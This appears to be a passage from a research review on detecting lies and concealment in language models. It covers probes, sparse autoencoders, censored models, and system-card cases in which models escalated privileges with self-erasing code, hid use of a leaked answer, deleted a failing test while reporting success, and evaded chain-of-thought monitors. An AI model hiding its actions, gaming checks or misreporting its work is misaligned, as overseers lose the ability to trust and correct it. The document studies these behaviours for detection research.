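The simplest detector is the censored model itself. The team showed it a question and its own answer, presented as another model's work, and asked whether the answer was accurate, unbiased and not evasive. Balanced accuracy was 0.86 for Qwen3-32B and 0.83 for the smaller model. When GPT-4.1 mini judged the same answers, the figures were 0.92 and 0.96. A model can thus often detect a falsehood that it has just produced.

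Both models did worse when asked about their own conduct. After an answer, the team asked the model whether it had made any inaccurate or biased statements. Balanced accuracy fell to 0.75 for the larger model and 0.34 for the smaller one, which is worse than chance. The smaller model said yes after 51.6% of its truthful answers but only 20.5% of its untruthful ones. Its censorship may include defending what it has said, or it may just be bad at answering questions about its previous replies.

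The team also trained linear probes on pairs of identical true statements, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal. In each pair, one statement came with an instruction to give accurate information and the other with an instruction to give inaccurate information. They set the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies. Balanced accuracy was 0.71 on the larger model and 0.83 on the smaller one, although none of the training statements concerned Chinese politics.

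These results are better than those Cooney and colleagues got from a similar probe on trained organisms, where the median was 0.52 with the same threshold rule. But the censorship team chose the layer and the wording of the instructions partly by how well each probe did on the ten development questions, so the probes were somewhat tuned to this kind of falsehood. The threshold also carried over poorly to the larger model, where it flagged 85.7% of untruthful answers but also 43.0% of truthful ones, far above the intended 1%.

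The probes also did much worse on answers to the ten development questions than in the main test, with an AUROC of about 0.55 for both models, barely above chance. Ten questions are too few to settle how good the probes are, but the difference is a reason for caution.

### Near-perfect scores on the most extreme answers

Hollinsworth and colleagues reported much better results using the same 90 questions. They applied their probes, without retraining them on political falsehoods, to five Qwen3.5 models with 2 billion to 397 billion parameters and to Kimi K3, another Chinese model. After each answer, they added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's score when the reply was "Yes" with its score when the reply was "No". All four types of probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest, where the AUROCs ranged from 0.61 to 0.80.

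The models' preference for "No" over "Yes" after the same question was a less reliable signal than the probes. Its AUROC was 0.70 to 0.96 on the Qwen3.5 models, although it separated Kimi K3's answers almost perfectly. The probes therefore added information beyond most of the models' self-reports.

The labels came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which read each question and final answer and rated the answer's deceptiveness from 0 to 100. Its instructions defined deception to include evasion, denial, and repeating the government's position as established fact. Hollinsworth and colleagues used only answers that scored below 10 or above 90, which excluded between 81% and 92% of each model's answers. A score above 90 generally means outright denial or aggressive insistence on the official view.

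The stricter rule narrows the test considerably for Qwen3.5-397B, a model both teams examined. It contradicted at least one reference fact in 43.8% of its answers in the earlier study, but only 3.7% of its answers counted as deceptive under the stricter rule.

Leaving out the middle makes the labels more reliable, because it is often unclear whether a hedged or partial answer is a lie. It also makes the task easier. Suppose that a detector correctly orders 99% of pairs in which both answers are extreme, but only 70% of other pairs. If 15% of the lies and 15% of the honest answers are extreme, about 2% of all pairs contain two extreme answers. The AUROC over every answer would then be:

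(0.0225 × 0.99) + (0.9775 × 0.70) = 0.71

The 70% is invented, and the probes may do much better than that on ordinary answers. In one published example, two answers to a question about Hong Kong's 2019 district elections were rated 85 and 8 for deceptiveness, and the probe also scored the first higher. The main result excluded that first answer because a rating of 85 was too low. One example isn't enough to judge how the probes perform on other excluded answers, so 0.98 is best read as their accuracy on clear cases.

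The honest answers also came from only 2 to 22 of the questions, depending on the model, so a probe could gain some of its accuracy by responding to differences between topics. A stronger test would compare honest and deceptive answers to the same question and include ordinary mixed answers.

Within these limits, the probes' thresholds carried over well. Hollinsworth and colleagues set the thresholds to flag 5% of honest answers in their own dataset. On the four larger Qwen3.5 models, two of the four probe types caught between 86% and 100% of the deceptive answers and flagged at most 4% of the honest ones. The choice of probe mattered more on Kimi K3, where the two types that combine information from many tokens caught every deceptive answer but the simplest type caught only 17%.

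### Whether censorship counts as deception

One reason to call these answers deception is that the model knows the facts. It can state them, often marks its own false answer as inaccurate, and gives more of the truth after training unrelated to the topic. Another reason is that a user who believes the answer is left with a false belief that suits the aims behind the censorship. Casademunt and colleagues accordingly describe the models' behaviour as deceptive.

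But a model that knows a fact in one setting may not believe it in another. Pretraining text contains both official and independent accounts of these events, and a model can learn which account fits which speaker. The text-completion prompt asks for the words of an "Unbiased AI", so the model may be playing another role rather than confessing. The self-classification results are stronger evidence of belief because they don't require the model to play an unbiased character. But the request begins by saying the user is testing a model for lies, which might encourage the model to find fault.

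If the models do hold the relevant beliefs, many of their answers are knowingly false. Strategic deception also requires an aim, and the evidence that the models have one is weak. The developers may want users to believe the official account, but a model can serve that aim without sharing it. Neither study tested whether a censored model changes its answer depending on what the reader already knows or whether anyone is checking it. The behaviour could belong at the dog's level on the scale that Smith and colleagues borrow from animal research.

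Some results fit a learned response better than a plan. Qwen3-32B's honesty score was almost the same with written reasoning on (42.1) as with it off (42.8), so it didn't need to reason in words to produce the false answers. Adding random chat to the prompt made it more truthful, although the chat gave it no reason to answer differently. When DeepSeek-R1 answered truthfully after a series of factual questions, its reasoning often mentioned those questions before it complied with the sensitive request. This shows that the model paid some attention to context, but not that it was trying to influence what a reader believes.

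Testing on censored models therefore removes some of the differences between trained-in secrets and strategic deception but leaves the most important ones. These tests show that probes and black-box methods can work on falsehoods from a real training pipeline, without an uncensored copy of the model for comparison. But the auditors knew which topics to ask about and had reference facts for checking the answers. Researchers have developed automated ways to find censored topics without that advance knowledge, which would make the search more realistic.

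The model's lack of a stake in the audit matters most for self-classification, the easiest of the successful detectors to run. Self-classification works when a model will honestly judge a falsehood presented as someone else's. A model that was deceiving people to protect an aim could recognise the answer as its own and have a reason to approve it. Probes don't depend on the model's judgment. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested their probes on agents told to carry out a side task without the user noticing. At the same false-alarm rate, the best probes caught more of the side-task steps than text monitors did. But researchers had given those agents both the task and the instruction to hide it.

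## What has been seen inside frontier models that conceal their actions

Those agents hid a task because researchers had told them to. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes early versions of the model covering up their own rule-breaking during ordinary work, without being told to. Few published cases so closely resemble the danger that detection methods are meant to catch. The company also reports what its tools detected in the model's activations at the time.

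These cases are better evidence about detection if the tool found the episode than if it only explained it. A tool finds an episode if its signal first alerts someone to it, and explains one if investigators already know that something happened and use the tool to learn more. Investigators explaining an episode already have the right transcript and know which tokens to examine and what kind of feature would be relevant. A tool that has to pick one transcript out of a million gets none of that help. Explained episodes also can't show how many the tool would have missed, because nobody examines an episode they don't know about.

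### A search through training transcripts

Anthropic used two main tools. One was a sparse autoencoder trained on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. The other, which it calls an activation verbalizer, is an earlier version of Mythos Preview trained to describe single activations in ordinary language. It resembles an activation oracle but was trained without supervised examples. Anthropic warns that the verbalizer may invent details, and treats a concept as solidly established only when it appears consistently in the descriptions, especially across several tokens.

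The company used the SAE to search transcripts from reinforcement learning. Researchers listed concepts they cared about, including deception, distress and reward hacking (scoring well by means that a task's designers did not intend). An automated pipeline wrote contrasting pairs of texts for each concept and picked out the features that separated them. Researchers added other features they had noticed while studying individual transcripts. The pipeline then flagged a transcript whenever

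max f(t) > q

Here f(t) is a feature's activation at token t, the maximum is over the whole transcript, and q is the 99th percentile for a calibration set.

If the calibration set resembles the transcripts being searched, each feature will flag about 1% of them whether or not anything is wrong. If there were twenty features, a number chosen only for illustration, and they fired independently, together they would flag about 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18). Most of the sorting therefore happens after the transcripts are flagged. A Claude model grouped the flagged transcripts, and the pipeline dropped groups in which a feature had fired for a harmless reason, such as the model under study reading about deception or writing fiction that involved it. Researchers read the most worrying of the remaining groups.

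Anthropic describes three episodes that this search found. In one, the model looked through the file system for information on how its task would be scored, while a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" was active. In another, it ran commands outside the tools it had for the task, and features for snooping and bypassing security were active. In the third, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active while it considered emptying them, although the result was a valid solution.

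These are real findings of behaviour that nobody had planted in a frontier model, but none of the three accounts describes the model misleading anyone. Flagging the third as deception would be close to a false alarm. Anthropic had another reason to care about it, which was that rewarding a model for doing something it represents as wrong might teach it to ignore restrictions elsewhere.

It is also unclear how much the activation search found that reading the text would not. In a separate review, Claude Opus 4.6 summarised several hundred thousand training transcripts and rated how concerning each summary was. It flagged the model for widening its own access in about 0.2% of episodes. In some of these, the model got from a restricted graphical interface to a command line, as it did in the activation search's second example. Anthropic doesn't report which episodes only the activation search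 caught, and gives no miss rate or false-alarm rate.

Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that the search revealed, but it never used the feature activations directly as a training signal. This makes the search more trustworthy, because a model rewarded for keeping those features inactive might learn to misbehave without activating them.

### Two cover-ups

The two cover-ups come from internal sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In the first, the model needed to change files it had no permission to edit. It found a way to run code with privileges it wasn't supposed to have, and designed the code to disable itself afterwards. The model's description of the plan included the word "sneaky", but it also left a code comment saying that the self-removal would keep later file comparisons clean, which Anthropic accepts is technically plausible. Someone reading only the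 text would see the workaround and might believe the excuse.

The text leaves open whether the excuse was true, but the activations, if read accurately, suggest that it was false. Features for backdoors and malware were active while the model planned, and features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active as it wrote and ran the self-erasing code. The verbalizer described the last step as a "cleanup to avoid detection".

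In the second session, the model had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. It submitted that number without disclosing where it came from. It also widened the margin of error it reported, reasoning in writing that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight". (Elsewhere in the card, a summary of what appears to be the same episode has the model trying to solve the problem independently and making sure its answer isn't too accurate.)

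This session provides the closest thing to a control, since the features can be compared before and after the answer appeared. No worrying features were active when the model wrote the broad search, which is consistent with it finding the answer by accident. Features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active once the answer appeared, and features for avoiding suspicion became active when the model chose its margin of error. The active features therefore changed with the information the model had and what it was doing, but this comparison comes from a single transcript. Anthropic doesn't report how often the same features are active when a model handles privileged data properly.

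Anthropic doesn't state outright how it found either session, but the circumstances suggest that it used the tools to explain the sessions rather than to find them. It describes the activation search as covering training transcripts, whereas these sessions came from employees' use of the model. A separate automated system monitors that use, and Anthropic reports that this system found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts. In both sessions, the model also wrote something that a monitor reading the text could have caught. Anthropic presents the activations mainly as evidence that the model was aware it was deceiving, including where its written reasoning was ambiguous.

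Such a reading still helps an investigator decide whether a model broke a rule by mistake or hid something on purpose, which affects what the developer should do next. But it doesn't show how many cover-ups investigators would have found by using the same features to search all the sessions.

### What the features mean

These episodes can reasonably be called strategic deception under the definition that Smith and colleagues use. Widening a margin of error so that a reader won't become suspicious is an attempt to create a false belief for a purpose. But Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was only trying to finish the user's task, by unwanted means, and had no unrelated hidden goal.

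Some of the concealment may come from imitation. In one experiment, researchers cut off transcripts just before a misaligned action and had the pretrained model and the final model continue them. The final model cheated on tasks more often than the pretrained model, but deceived or concealed slightly less often. The tendency to continue such transcripts with concealment was therefore present before post-training. Anthropic cautions that the transcripts may hint at misbehaviour before the cutoff, which a pretrained model would naturally continue.

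Feature labels also need careful interpretation. In one session, a feature for unsafe and risky code was active while the model searched for login credentials it hadn't been given. Researchers varied the feature's strength and let the model continue. Weakening the feature reduced the searching because the model no longer considered that approach. Strengthening it also reduced the searching, because the model declared the task unsafe and refused. Anthropic concludes that the feature represents both the risky action and the fact that it is bad. A detector based on this feature might therefore respond as strongly when the model is about to refuse as when it is about to go ahead.

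Features and verbalizer descriptions can also support different conclusions about what a model believes. In another session, a safety classifier stopped the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script. The model acknowledged that the block was right, then planned to leave a place where the user could add the setting later. Features for secrecy and policy violation were active, but the verbalizer's descriptions presented the plan as legitimate. Anthropic interprets the features as registering the circumvention without showing that the model thought it was wrong. Detecting a lie requires evidence of what the model believed, and the features alone would have made the model look guiltier than the verbalizer's descriptions did.

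Choosing features after the fact makes this worse, because an SAE has a great many features and an investigator who already suspects concealment will notice the ones with suitable labels. Szablewski and colleagues checked for this in their work on trained-in behaviours by scoring models for behaviours the models didn't have. Anthropic reports no equivalent check for the cover-ups, such as asking someone to identify the dishonest session from the feature labels alone.

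### Reasoning that never reached the page

Two training episodes offer better evidence that a model's activations can contain information missing from its text. In the first, the model had to do a task without macros or scripts. It used macros anyway, and in its script it defined an unused variable indicating that it had used none. The verbalizer's descriptions at that point mentioned "potential checkers" and a trick, though the model had written nothing about anyone checking its work.

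In the second, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying the test files. Its fix broke a different test, so it deleted that test's file and later reported success without mentioning the deletion. In its written reasoning, it treated the file as a redundant old version. The verbalizer produced descriptions about a grader for roughly 10% of the tokens, including worry about a penalty for deleting tests.

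Anthropic did not test whether this apparent reasoning about graders affected what the model did. In the second case, the SAE showed a feature for knowingly breaking rules but nothing about graders. The company is inclined to trust the verbalizer because the theme recurred so often, and suspects that the SAE was too small to have learned a feature for it. But the prompt in that episode described how the model would earn reward, so some of the verbalizer's descriptions may reflect the prompt more than any private reasoning. Activation oracles have the same problem.

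The table summarises the episodes and how each came to light.

| Episode | Concealment | Clues in the text | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for scoring information | None described | The search itself | Activation search |
| Commands outside the provided tools | None described | The commands | Activation search |
| Emptying files it could not delete | None described | The stated plan | Activation search |
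| Permissions workaround | Self-erasing code | "Sneaky", but with an innocent excuse | Not stated; probably monitoring of use |
| Leaked answer | Widened margin of error | Reasoning about appearances | Not stated; probably monitoring of use |
| False compliance marker | False statement in code | The macros contradict the marker | Not stated |
| Deleted test | Deletion left out of the report | The deletion command | Not stated |

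Only the episodes with no described concealment are confirmed to have been found through the activation search. Even where the verbalizer suggested reasoning that the model hadn't written down, a monitor could have found a discrepancy by comparing the model's actions with its instructions and final report.

### Lies that researchers provoked

In experiments, researchers can have a model produce many lies and many truthful answers under similar conditions, which provides the honest comparisons these case studies lack. The drawback is that the researchers also give the model its reason to lie.

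In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) studied models that respond to dangerous requests with fake help, which looks harmful but contains deliberate errors that make it useless. They gave more than 80 models an explicit choice between refusing, complying and faking, with an example of each. Some models often chose to fake, while GPT-5 and Kimi-K2 almost never did. General capability did not reliably predict the choice (r = 0.21, p = 0.18), and neither did a model's tendency to lie on the MASK benchmark.

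Fake answers are hard to detect from the text alone. When the researchers instructed models to write them, every automated judge of harmful answers that they tried failed to detect them, and more capable models wrote more convincing fakes. The researchers therefore used probes of the kind Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues designed, trained in much the same way as the linear probes used on the censored models.

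The researchers used school maths problems rewritten around harmful themes so that they could verify when the model lied. They used a system prompt to instruct the model to handle harmful questions by being strategically dishonest. They counted a correct answer to the harmful version of a problem as honest, and a wrong answer as a lie if the model could solve the harmless version. Both groups of answers concerned harmful subjects, which makes it harder for a probe to succeed just by recognising the subject.

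They scored each detector with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged answers that are lies) and recall (the share of lies that get flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For example, a detector with precision 0.75 and recall 0.60 has an F1 of 0.67. Unlike balanced accuracy, F1 has no fixed chance level, because the score from guessing depends on how common lies are. The next table compares the probe with two models that read the suspect's reasoning and its answer.

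| Model examined | Probe F1 | GPT-5 reading the text | GPT-4.1 Nano reading the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Nemotron-32B | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average over all eight models | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.44 |

The probes worked on the larger models and mostly failed on the small ones. They did about as well as GPT-5 reading the text, probably because the models wrote down their plan to deceive. The probe's score is averaged over the reasoning tokens as well as the answer, so it covers the passages where the plan appears. The probes gave no meaningful signal for models whose written reasoning did not reflect what they were doing. These results may also be somewhat optimistic, because they come from whichever layer did best, and an auditor without labelled lies could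 not choose a layer that way.

The probes flagged at least 99.6% of fake answers to dangerous requests for the three 32-billion-parameter models. They flagged between 0.5% and 4.8% of answers to ordinary requests. This comparison is weaker than the maths test because the two sets of answers differ in subject as well as honesty. A further experiment gave Qwen3-32B the same dangerous requests under different system prompts. The probe flagged 96% of answers produced under a prompt telling the model to fake, and classified both refusals and real compliance under a safety prompt as honest. So the probe wasn't simply responding to harmful subjects, though it could have been responding to the instruction to fake, which was present in only one condition.

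To test the probe without an instruction to lie, Panfilov and colleagues fine-tuned QwQ-32B to answer harmful maths questions wrongly. The model often mistook these questions for ordinary maths and answered correctly, and the probe still separated the wrong answers from the right ones. This is evidence that the probe detects more than the instruction to lie. But the deception was a trained-in habit, so the result leaves open whether the probe would detect deception that a model chose strategically. The researchers measured spontaneous choices in one experiment and tested their probes mainly on instructed lies in others.

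Steering QwQ-32B by adding or subtracting the probe's direction moved its rate of wrong answers on the maths test between 5% and 96%. When the model could choose whether to fake, the same intervention lowered dishonesty by 22% or raised it by 27%. The direction therefore has some influence on chosen dishonesty, but much less than on instructed dishonesty.

### When the "deception" features stayed quiet

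SAEs did much worse in *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), a study based on a party game of hidden roles. Each model received an invented transcript in which it was secretly the leader of one faction and close to winning, and the other players demanded to know its allegiance. The rules included an unenforced law against lying. All 38 models lied at least once.

That result is weaker evidence of how often models lie than it might seem. The researchers ran between 2 and 30 trials per model, and a model that lied 10% of the time would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of lying at least once in 30 trials. Lying is also a normal move in this kind of game, so a model's lie may be more role-play than an attempt to deceive someone.

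DeLeeuw and colleagues examined the lies with publicly available SAEs whose features had automatic labels. Features labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive in most of the lies. Only one of the expected features, labelled as secrecy in interactions, was reliably active. Turning features up or down could stop a model from mentioning bananas, but when the researchers did this with more than 100 deception-related features in Llama 3.3 70B, none of the changes stopped the model from lying about its faction.

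The study is a good reason to be cautious about feature labels, but it doesn't show that the activations contained no sign of lying. Automatic labels are based on the text that tends to activate a feature, and a feature that activates on stories about betrayal may have nothing to do with the model's own dishonesty. Anthropic partly avoided this problem by choosing features that separated contrasting examples. Also, a feature might help detect a lie even if steering with it doesn't stop the lie, because a feature can accompany behaviour without controlling it.

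DeLeeuw and colleagues reported better results when they ignored the labels. They gave Llama 70B 149 prompts about insider trading and compared the overall pattern of SAE activity when the model executed a trade with the pattern when it refused. The two looked clearly different, but the features that differed most were about quantities in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. One would expect these features to differ between making a trade and refusing to. The experiment separated compliance from refusal, but a model can make a forbidden trade without lying about it.

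Later work shows that this problem is narrower than the paper's subtitle implies when it calls current safety tools "blind". Luikham's probes and those of Hollinsworth and colleagues, trained on labelled examples of honesty and dishonesty, detected many lies. They don't depend on anyone having named the right SAE feature.

### Claims that monitoring found no strategic deception

Anthropic's monitoring found no long-horizon strategic deception in Mythos Preview. In September, the company reported the same for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one newer model (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). In fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, the newer model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Anthropic judged that these actions served the user's task rather than an independent goal.

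The claims rest mainly on automated monitoring of the model's use, supported by human review and tests before release. Their strength depends on how often the monitoring would catch such deception if it occurred. Suppose deception occurs at a rate r, the monitor catches a share c of it, and n completions pass through the monitor. The chance of finding nothing is about e^(−nrc). If the monitor finds nothing, the highest rate that is still plausible at the usual 95% level is therefore:

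r = 3 / (n × c)

With a million completions, r could be as high as 6 in a million if the monitor catches half of all deception, and 300 in a million if it catches only 1%. Both catch rates are invented, because nobody has measured the real one on deception that arose by itself. A strategically deceptive model could also wait for situations that the monitor handles badly, and then the formula's upper limit on r would be too low.

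In one test, Anthropic told models to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without alerting a monitor that read their reasoning. Mythos Preview completed both tasks undetected in roughly 4–5% of attempts, compared with 0–3% for Claude Opus 4.6. It did better because it kept the side task out of its written reasoning. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at hiding side tasks, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

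Tests before release have already missed important behaviour. A team spent 24 hours checking Mythos Preview for misalignment before employees could use it widely as an agent, and found no coherent harmful goals. Anthropic later acknowledged that this check had missed the most concerning behaviours, which emerged only during monitored use. Long sessions were hard to simulate, and the behaviours were rare.

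Other results do support the company's conclusion. A model could try to evade testing by misbehaving so rarely that it probably wouldn't do so during a test. When researchers asked Mythos Preview to take an action 1% of the time, without giving it a source of randomness or a working method, it never took the action in 4,000 attempts. A model might also behave well because it recognises a test. Activation readings suggested that Mythos Preview was considering the possibility of a test in about 29% of audit conversations, mostly without saying so. Suppressing the associated activation directions in an early version modestly increased misbehaviour, but no audit transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception.

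That experiment had a proper control, steering with unrelated directions, which had a smaller effect. The verbalizer detected test awareness in 7.6% of audit turns, including those where the model also put it into words, compared with only seven of about 2,700 turns from internal use. However, a probe built for the same purpose was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer, so researchers can't be sure how much of the model's awareness they suppressed.

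Anthropic's monitoring has also not covered all internal use of its frontier agents. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) announced that the company had extended its offline monitoring to most other forms of internal use, so earlier reports of finding nothing covered less. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview says the company had tested one key component of its monitoring system against deliberate attempts to defeat it, but not the full system.

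Outside critics have questioned the reasoning behind these claims. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examines Anthropic's argument that its assessment would probably have detected coherent misalignment in Mythos Preview. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that monitoring written reasoning misses whatever a model doesn't write down, and that evaluators from the same family of models may agree because they share assumptions. Both problems make it less reassuring when an assessment finds no sign of deception, though neither is evidence that a model is deceiving anyone.

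In its September card, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". Both there and in its August risk report, the company attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, though monitoring had still found no long-horizon strategic deception.

### Whether any tool has caught concealment first

No tool validated on trained-in secrets has been publicly shown to catch concealment that researchers hadn't planned before the model's words or actions revealed it. Probes have caught many lies that researchers provoked, but often did no better than a model reading the text. The activation verbalizer produced the most interesting evidence of unwritten reasoning, but Anthropic doesn't report how it found the episodes involved.

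Developers have mostly used white-box tools to study behaviour they had already noticed. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes activation oracles and SAE features as practical tools for investigating model behaviour. In June, Anthropic used interpretability to conclude that Mythos 5 was aware, while taking some reckless actions, that they broke rules. An investigator can learn a lot from such results, but they don't show whether the tools could have detected the behaviour before anyone had noticed it.

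The SAE search of Mythos Preview's training came closest to raising an alarm, though results on trained-in secrets gave no particular reason to choose SAEs. They added little on AuditBench and were excellent on only one of Cywiński and colleagues' three secrets. But in those tests an auditor had to name a particular hidden fact or behaviour, while Anthropic's search only had to rank transcripts for somebody to read. A tool can be poor at the first task and still useful for the second, so weak results on trained-in secrets don't rule out using SAEs as an alarm.

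## What evidence would connect the two cases

When a developer asks a new model whether it has a hidden goal, the model will usually deny it and the lie detector will usually stay quiet. What the developer learns from this depends on how many such lies the detector would have caught. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model is hiding a goal, and the detector wrongly flags 2% of honest denials. If it catches a share c of false denials, the chance that the model is hiding a goal after passing the test is:

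0.01 × (1 − c) / (0.01 × (1 − c) + 0.99 × 0.98)

| Share of false denials caught | Source of the figure | Chance of a hidden goal after no alarm | Chance after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | Bird Labs model, business customer | 0.06% | 32% |
| 40% | Median of eight organisms | 0.6% | 17% |
| 30% | Assumed | 0.7% | 13% |
| 2% | Bird Labs model, free customer | 1.0% | 1% |

The 1% starting chance is also an assumption. The highest and lowest catch rates come from Hollinsworth and colleagues, who questioned a single model in two contexts. In one of those contexts, the model may not have believed it had the goal. Across their eight organisms, the same type of probe caught between 5% and 94% of the lies.

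The same clean result could therefore mean that the risk has fallen sixteenfold or hasn't changed. To know which, the developer needs a catch rate that applies to goals nobody deliberately trained into the model.

### The circularity of proving a lie

Model organisms can't easily supply that rate, because proving that an organism is lying is already a form of lie detection, a circularity that Cooney and colleagues describe. In the contests they propose, a red team builds lying models and a blue team tries to catch them. The red team would have to leave out any model whose lies it couldn't prove, and those are the models most likely to lower the catch rate.

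The contests could still be useful, because the model's belief only has to be visible in one part of its output, and researchers can test the detector on another. Cooney and colleagues used the chain of thought to select lies, but tested most of their detectors on the final answer or on replies to follow-up questions. Those detectors had median balanced accuracies between 0.50 and 0.65. The chain-of-thought detector had 0.82, but selecting lies through the chain of thought favoured it.

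This approach also depends on models writing down what they are hiding, and they may be doing so less. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September, reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could underperform on purpose without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as reporting "significantly lower full-context monitorability" than Sol's. According to another passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI ran its tests with and without an incentive to evade the monitors.

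OpenAI notes that its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign of reasoning hidden in code, and Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. These results are better evidence that Astra can hide its reasoning than that it tends to. But that ability alone makes it harder to label lies by reading the chain of thought, because a chain of thought that shows no deception is weaker evidence of an honest answer.

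Smith and colleagues foresaw several ways this could happen. Models might do more unwritten reasoning in a single pass, encode their reasoning in innocent-looking text, or reason in activations instead of words. Developers can also cause it by accident. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite incidents in which training put pressure on the chain of thought, which can teach a model to keep some things out of it.

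### Checking beliefs in other ways

Cooney and colleagues sort the other evidence that a model holds a belief into evidence from its behavior, from its internals, and from how it acquired the belief. They consider no single kind sufficient. They also warn that a check can alter the belief it is meant to measure, for example if a prefilled answer contains part of the secret.

One behavioural check is to set tasks where the belief matters but nobody asks about it. When Cooney and colleagues did this with their gender models, the versions built on Qwen 3.6 27B assumed the trained gender in 78% of cases and those built on Qwen 3.5 27B in 60%. The original female model from Cywiński and colleagues still assumed the user was male 23% of the time. But the Qwen figures include cases where the assumption appeared only in the chain of thought, so a fully independent check would have to count only the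 answers.

Another check is to ask the question first without any pressure. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions and kept those a model answered with the same letter all ten times. They then added a hint pointing to a different answer. If the model switched, they asked whether it would have given the same answer without the hint, and compared the probes' scores for "yes" and "no". Smith and colleagues warn that a prompt can sincerely change a model's belief, but "yes" would still be false if the hint had done so.

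On most of the models, the highest-capacity probe, with its threshold fixed on other data, caught 53–97% of the false cases and flagged at most 7% of the honest ones. It flagged far too many honest answers on the two models with the fewest active parameters. This is good evidence that probes can detect falsehoods without reading the chain of thought, which the researchers had removed for most models. But a lie about a hint's influence may not resemble a lie about a lasting goal.

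Hollinsworth and colleagues used an activation oracle as their second check for hidden goals. On the model trained to underperform at maths, where the probe did worst, the oracle caught only 18 of 282 lies at a 2% false-alarm rate. That fits their suggestion that the model didn't believe it had the goal, but both tools read activations from the same model, so they may have missed the same signal. The researchers also kept only lies that a chain-of-thought monitor had flagged, so the test still had the original difficulty.

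A better test would use the model's behaviour on unrelated tasks to establish what it believes, then compare how often detectors catch its lies when the chain of thought mentions that belief and when it doesn't. If detectors caught both equally often, results from model organisms with readable reasoning could reasonably apply to models that don't write out their plans. If they missed most of the lies in the second group, the published detection rates would be too high for those models.

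Smith and colleagues propose a way to test a lie detector without labelling which statements are lies. Two equally capable models play a game in which lying sometimes helps, and one of them gets the detector. Without it, each should win about half the time. If the player with the detector wins more often, the detector is providing useful information. If not, either the detector found nothing or the player couldn't use what it found.

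The games would have to vary, because a detector could otherwise learn to recognise a role that usually involves lying, rather than the lies themselves. Smith and colleagues also found that current models struggle to lie in such games without a private scratchpad. Researchers would therefore need to show that the detector provides information an opponent couldn't get by reading the scratchpad.

### Finding the context where a goal is active

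The Bird Labs result shows how much a catch rate can depend on where the auditor looks. A fuller test would use models whose goals are active only in certain contexts, and auditors who don't know which contexts those are. The auditors would question each model in many settings taken from ordinary use. If they found most of the goals, an audit that found nothing would be reassuring even for a model that behaves differently with different users. If they succeeded only when told where to look, a clean audit would apply only to the contexts they had tried.

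Hollinsworth and colleagues did part of this by first giving each organism a task that brought out its hidden behaviour, then asking about its goal. The probe's AUROC rose for all eight models, with the largest rise, from 0.63 to 0.93, in the one that underperforms at maths. But the models were now denying behaviour shown earlier in the conversation, and some of the improvement may have come from that visible contradiction, which makes a lie easier to detect. An auditor would also have to know which task brings out the behaviour.

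Questioning a model in more contexts helps, but it multiplies false alarms. Suppose a goal is active in 5% of contexts, where the detector catches 94% of denials. In the other contexts it flags 2%, as it does for a model with no hidden goal. Over 50 contexts, the chance of at least one alarm is:

1 − (1 − (0.05 × 0.94 + 0.95 × 0.02))⁵⁰ = 0.97

An honest model would also set off at least one alarm 64% of the time (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). These figures assume that errors in different contexts are independent. A broad search would thus find most such goals, but only if the auditors could investigate each alarm and tell which were real.

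### Training the same behaviour in different ways

To test whether a secret's origin matters, researchers could train the same hidden goal and denial into three copies of a model. One copy would get narrow fine-tuning, another integrated training, and the third reinforcement learning that rewarded pursuing the goal and hiding it without showing the model what to write. They would match the copies for how often they pursued the goal and denied having it, check that each believed it had the goal, and run the same detectors on all three.

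Similar catch rates would remove one of the main objections to learning from trained-in secrets. If the detectors did much worse on the copy trained with reinforcement learning, results from narrow fine-tuning would be a poor guide to how well the detectors work on goals that arise during ordinary development. But a failure would be hard to interpret without the belief check, because reinforcement learning might have taught the model to be evasive without teaching it to believe it was hiding something.

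Szablewski and colleagues have compared narrow and integrated training, but they used harmless behaviours that the models had no reason to hide. Marks and colleagues used both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train the model in their auditing game. The model's trained objective extended to flaws in the reward model that it hadn't encountered in training, which Cooney and colleagues consider some of the strongest published evidence of a real belief.

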